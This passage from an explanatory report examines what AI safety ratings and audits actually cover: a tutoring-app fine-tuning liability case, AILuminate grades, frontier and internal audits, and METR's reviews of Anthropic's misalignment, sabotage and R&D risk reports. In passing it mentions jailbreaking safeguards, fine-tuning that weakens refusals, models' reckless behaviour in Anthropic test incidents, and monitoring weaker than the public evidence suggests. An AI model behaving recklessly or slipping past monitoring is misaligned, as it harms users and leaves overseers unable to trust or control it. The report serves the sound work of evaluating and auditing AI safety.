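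A company's certificate would still be a poor basis for deciding claims about one of its models. A certified developer might release a model after careless testing, and someone hurt by a customer's misuse of it would have no claim unless the carelessness was gross. Damages for most individual injuries would also be far below a $500 million ceiling.

Competition among the certifying bodies could weaken standards too, because developers would choose who audits them. Ball responds that the government could revoke a body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it has certified. That gives developers a reason to avoid a lax body, but it might also make officials reluctant to act against one that has certified several large companies. Requiring the bodies to put up their own capital and publish their test results would help.

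The proposal also needs a workable definition of misuse. A customer who uses a model to plan a shooting has clearly misused it. The term is harder to apply to a depressed teenager who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards, or to a tutoring firm whose fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals. If the firm's fine-tuning counts as customer misuse, a certified developer could avoid a claim even if it had encouraged the fine-tuning and given no warning.

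### The dieting advice, claim by claim

Suppose the tutoring firm's fine-tuning did weaken the model's refusals, and the family sues everyone involved. A good rating would help some defendants more than others:

| Defendant | What the family would try to show | Rating most useful to the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring firm, for a defect | The app was less safe than people are entitled to expect | A test of the app as the pupil used it |
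| Tutoring firm, for negligence | A careful firm would have tested the model after fine-tuning it | The same test, if the firm ran it before release |
| Developer, for a defective component | The original model was already defective and made the app defective | A test of the original weights on similar questions |
| Developer, for negligence | It tested poorly or failed to warn customers about fine-tuning | Records of its tests and warnings for this model |
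| Host | Its settings or its quantized copy caused the bad answer | A comparison of its copy with the firm's version |
| School | It chose the app carelessly or ignored an alert | An independent rating of the app |

The developer's good grade and a test of the original weights do almost nothing to help the tutoring firm against the defect claim, because the family is complaining about an app that contains different weights. Proof that the original model was faulty would not clear the firm either, since the firm sold the finished app, but it would help the firm recover money from the developer.

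In a negligence claim, a good rating of the original weights is evidence that the firm chose its model sensibly. It doesn't excuse the firm for skipping tests after fine-tuning, because much published research describes the risk. The rating may even hurt the firm's defense, because a report that excludes modified versions would show that the firm had a warning.

For the developer, a good test of its original weights is directly relevant, provided it used the same version and included questions like the pupil's. Investigators could go further by replaying the pupil's conversation. They would put it to the fine-tuned model and to the original, with the same system prompt and filter, many times each. If the rates of dangerous answers are r₁ for the fine-tuned model and r₀ for the original, then the share of the fine-tuned model's dangerous answers that the original would not have given is at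 least:

1 − r₀/r₁

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives dangerous advice in 80 of 200 replays and the original does so in 10. Even if all 10 are among the 80, the other 70 are new, so the chance that fine-tuning made the difference is at least 70/80, or 88%. That comfortably meets the general standard in civil courts, which is that something is more likely than not. If the original had given dangerous advice in 50 replays, the minimum would be 30/80, or 38%. The replays would then not establish that fine-tuning was responsible, and the original model's developer would have to explain why it failed a quarter of the time.

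A good company grade would help the developer much less. It might support a claim that the company usually takes care, but the dispute is about one model and one customer. The evidence behind the grade could be more useful than the grade itself. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider how companies protect their models against harmful fine-tuning, and a lawyer could ask what protections the developer had put in place.

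A bad rating probably helps a claimant more than a good one helps a defendant, because it can show that the company knew about a danger. The tutoring firm's own tests can show this too. But a dated test of the version on sale that day is the best evidence the firm could have that it took care, unless the test found the dangerous dieting advice and the firm released the app anyway.

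## How auditors and benchmark makers set the scope of a test

The tutoring firm's dated test would help it in court only if the firm could show exactly what it had tested. Everyone who assesses AI has to decide exactly what they are testing before they start, and benchmark makers, auditors and safety researchers decide this in quite different ways.

### A grade for whatever answers the prompt

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, grades a "system under test", which is whatever takes in a prompt and returns a response. This can be a model on its own or a model with filters around it. MLCommons lists bare models separately from AI systems with added safeguards, so the same weights can correctly receive one grade on their own and a different grade with safeguards.

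Ghosh and colleagues introduced version 1.0 in a 2025 paper. Testers send the system about 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps secret, covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified specialist advice. An automatic evaluator then decides which responses break the benchmark's rules. Apart from the top grade, the grades compare the system with a reference that MLCommons derived from two fairly small open-weight models:

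| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

Suppose the reference breaks the rules 4% of the time. A bare model that does so 7% of the time is rated Fair. If a filter stops four fifths of those responses, the model's rate falls to 1.4% and its rating rises to Very Good. The tutoring firm wrote its own filter, so it would learn little about its app from that rating.

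The grades also depend on the reference. If MLCommons replaced it with one that broke the rules only 2% of the time, the bare model would drop to Poor and the filtered one to Good, even though neither had changed. A grade should therefore come with the version numbers of both the benchmark and the model.

The evaluator has changed too. Version 1.0 used several AI judges, according to Messing, whose affiliations include MLCommons. Since version 1.2, the benchmark has used a single evaluator, trained by MLCommons, that always gives the same response the same verdict. This makes the grades repeatable, but the evaluator can make the same mistake every time. Such mistakes matter most near the top of the scale, where Excellent allows fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses. An evaluator that wrongly flagged one safe response in 200 would report about 60 violations in a flawless system.

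AILuminate's version 1.0 prompts also have no conversation before them, so the benchmark could not have detected the change in ChatGPT-4o's behaviour over 20 turns in the Princeton study, whatever safeguards surrounded the model.

### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess a frontier developer as a whole. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, which means judging the whole organisation by examining one part, such as a model. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so even good model tests can't cover all of it.

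The audit therefore covers models that no customer can use. A developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to code and computers long before the public sees it, and that model may lack the public product's filters. The audit also covers security, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring. It covers decision-making because someone has to act on a bad test result, and an auditor can find out whether executives are free to ignore it.

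Auditors would need access that matches the audit's scope, including model internals, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They would check the company's own claims, then compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues grade these audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. The best current audits reach this level, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, auditors would assume still less. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything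 important. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The levels measure how much confidence to place in the audit, so a company can get very poor results in an audit with a high level. If an AAL-2 audit finds that any employee could steal the weights, the high level makes that finding more credible.

A clean result from a higher-level audit is stronger evidence that a developer is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious security hole. A shallow audit finds such holes 30% of the time, a deep one finds them 90% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. The shallow audit passes the 80 sound developers and 14 of the others, so about 15% of those that pass have a hole. The deep audit passes the same 80 and only 2 of the others, so about 2% of those that pass have a hole. But the label "AAL-2" is the same whether a developer passed or failed, so a developer that advertised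 it without publishing the findings would reveal very little.

The auditors also have to be independent. The proposal calls for standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and a non-profit to oversee the auditors. Illinois's requirement for yearly outside audits will make auditor independence urgent by 2028, because a legal duty to hire an auditor increases demand for bad auditors as well as good ones.

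### Auditors on the payroll

A developer can also employ auditors of its own. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report directly to its board, which most large listed companies and banks already have them do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* applies the idea to AI developers and divides the work into three layers:

| Layer | What the auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
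|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, whether the tests are any good | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or override a release | Slow | Low | Low |
| All three together | Whether problems in one layer reach the people in another | Slow | High | Medium |

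Anthropic's test incidents had a cause in each layer: the models' reckless behavior, an open internet connection and the decision to release the more usable version of Mythos 5. A model audit might have found the reckless behavior but missed the internet connection and the release decision.

The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, and the one for governance looks optimistic. They write that governance structures change infrequently, but xAI and Anthropic each changed their safety frameworks within a year of publishing them. A yearly check may be enough to track who holds which job, but probably not what the company has promised.

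A yearly check is too slow for models. The researchers cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a developer could release three models between annual audits.

Internal auditors can see sensitive material without sending it outside the company, but the company pays their salaries. The researchers suggest that a chief auditor on staff bring in outside specialists. Even a frank internal audit may not help a school, because its findings go to the company's board. An outside auditor could read the findings, check a sample and publish a conclusion, which would cost less than a new audit.

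### A verdict on the models Anthropic had in July

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as a group. It covers the models that existed on July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable "Model 2" that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from these models' misalignment as "low".

The argument is that the models probably can't do much serious harm without being noticed, that they probably aren't severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they were. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, so the developer's record is some of the evidence about its new models.

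METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

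How long the "low" rating holds depends on why the risk was low. If safeguards had kept it low, they might do the same for the next model, but if the models couldn't do enough damage, the rating expires when Anthropic trains one that can. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. By the time METR published its review, more than three months after the July date, Anthropic had already released Opus 5, which the report didn't cover.

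The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the written argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not inspect the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic has since gone further and begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader told only that the risk was low would miss the second finding,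 which calls for action.

Giving the evaluator more access didn't give readers more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

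An earlier review shows that a poorly supported conclusion can still be right. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

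Anthropic's wording, "this model or a less capable one", works for automated research because a weaker model is presumably less able to automate research, so a test of the strongest model covers the rest. The same wording would fail for many other risks. Alibaba's two smallest Qwen3.5 models were the worst in their family at resisting jailbreaks, so a good result for a larger model would not have covered them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 argument that a sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. This approach can save work, provided somebody checks that each new model falls within the scope.

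METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) called assessing companies at regular intervals much more promising for misalignment than the usual review of one model at its public launch. That seems right for dangers that begin inside the company, but a company-wide assessment is little help to a school choosing an app.

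Each of these assessments could be accurate and still miss a serious failure:

| Assessment | What it judges | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | One system under test, bare or with safeguards | An employee steals the weights |
| Frontier AI audit | A developer's systems, security and decisions | The tutoring firm's fine-tuning weakens refusals |
| Internal audit | The controls the board asks about | The board ignores the findings |
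| METR's October review | Anthropic's argument about its July models and misalignment | A model gives a pupil bad dieting advice |
| METR's February to March assessment | AI agents inside four companies | A host serves customers a badly quantized copy |

### What a rating has to state

A reader can avoid many of these mistakes if the rating states what it covers. This is how an invented rating of the tutoring app might look:

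| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | The deployment, without the teacher or the staff who answer alerts |
| Version | App release 4.1, with the hash of the firm's fine-tuned, 8-bit weights |
| Configuration | The system prompt, filter, tools, memory, host and serving software that schools get |
| Date | September 7–11, 2026 |
| Intended use | Maths help in class for pupils aged 11 to 16, in conversations of up to 30 turns |
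| Evidence for transfer | 400 prompts put to both the 8-bit and the 16-bit weights; none for use outside class |
| Ends when | The weights, prompt, filter or host changes, a new jailbreak works, or a year passes |

The results and their margin of error would follow. Raters leave out the entry for transfer more often than any other. It should give the evidence for applying the result to anything other than the tested unit, and "none" is an acceptable entry. A buyer who reads "none for use outside class" knows to ask about home use before letting pupils take the app home.

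Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A rating needs both an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. With only a date, a one-year rating for an app that changes its model a week after testing would stay in force for 51 weeks after going out of date. The date is still needed because attackers get better even if the app stays the same, and because events can go unnoticed. The school can't see a change of host, so its contract should require the firm to report one, and the firm needs the same promise from the host.

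An expiry rule can also be too strict. If every change ended the rating, a firm that updated its app weekly would never have a valid one and would soon stop caring. Each result therefore needs its own expiry conditions. A new colour scheme shouldn't end any result. A new system prompt should end the results on refusals and long conversations, but needn't end a comparison of the 8-bit and 16-bit weights, which depends less on the prompt.

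It is harder to write a rule for safeguards that stop working, because the failure may go unnoticed. An outside summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters) and then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Its earlier estimate had relied on the filter working. A rating that depends on a filter should therefore include how often someone checks that the filter is on.

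### What the school could rely on

Suppose the school has three documents: a company grade for the developer, a government test of the original weights, and the tutoring firm's own full test of its fine-tuned 16-bit weights. The host has since converted those weights to 8 bits, and nobody has tested the finished app.

| Claim | Status | Reason, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a whistleblowing policy | Supported | The company raters checked, and the school can look it up |
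| The original weights refused most harmful requests in the government's test | Supported | For that file and setup only |
| The firm's fine-tuned weights refuse such requests | Supported | The firm tested them, though an outsider should repeat a sample |
| The host's 8-bit copy behaves the same way | Needs a local test | A few hundred prompts to both versions |
| The app behaves well over a long lesson | Needs a local test | Full-length conversations in the finished app |
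| A message about self-harm reaches the staff | Needs a local test | Test messages through the app, including its filter |
| Staff respond quickly to an alert | Needs a local test | Unannounced drills at the school |
| Thieves can't steal the developer's weights | No evidence | Company raters rarely see the security itself |
| The app is safe at home, with no teacher watching | No evidence | A separate test of that use |
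| Next year's version will be as safe | No evidence | A test of next year's version |

The three documents support only claims about what happened before the app took its present form. All three are good, so a school could easily mistake them for a complete file. Most of the missing tests would take little effort. Someone at the school could send the self-harm messages in an afternoon to check for the failure with perhaps the worst consequences.

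"No evidence" doesn't mean that a system is dangerous, and the gap may matter very little to the buyer. The school doesn't need evidence about weight theft, but it can't sensibly allow home use without evidence about unsupervised pupils.

### Sharing the cost

Testing every unit from scratch would take far more work than sharing results. Suppose a full test of a model takes 12,000 prompts and the extra tests for an app take 1,000. If 500 apps use the same model and each firm runs both sets of tests, they need 6.5 million prompts in total. If they share one test of the model, they need 512,000.

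That saving holds only if nobody changes the weights. If 100 of the 500 firms fine-tune the model, each needs a full test of its own version, and the total rises to about 1.7 million, with more than two thirds of it coming from those 100 firms. If a developer tested a few common kinds of fine-tuning and published the results, the firms could use them to choose what to test first, but they would still need to test their own versions.

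Reuse works best when the original tester publishes the verdict on every prompt. If the original model gives unsafe answers to 10% of 400 prompts and the host tests its copy on 400 different prompts from the same source, the margin of error on the difference between their unsafe-answer rates is about 4.2 percentage points. If the host uses the same prompts and only 3% of the verdicts change, the margin is about 1.7 points. Getting that precision with separate sets would take six times as many prompts.

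But benchmark makers have a good reason to keep prompts secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. The benchmark maker could instead keep the prompts and run the comparison for the host. It would need to store the original model's answers and charge for the service, but this would still be much cheaper than a second full test.

Testers can also get more precise results for the same money. Using the AILuminate responses, Messing found that testing fewer responses with more judges reduced the standard error by 9% on a fixed budget. Replacing one AI judge with three, each working from three versions of its instructions, would cut the error by an estimated 49% for nine times the cost. Repeating everything on a much larger scale would cut it by only another 5%, for 120 times the cost. A firm that can afford only one judge should probably save it for large differences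 and have a person read the borderline answers.

Different parts also need to be checked on different schedules. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of governance with reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic checks on whatever changes fastest. For the tutoring chain, an auditor might visit the developer once a year, the firm would retest when it changed the weights or prompt, and a script could send the app 50 fixed questions every night. The questions can't show that the app is safe, but if the answers suddenly changed, the firm would know to start testing before the pupils arrived.
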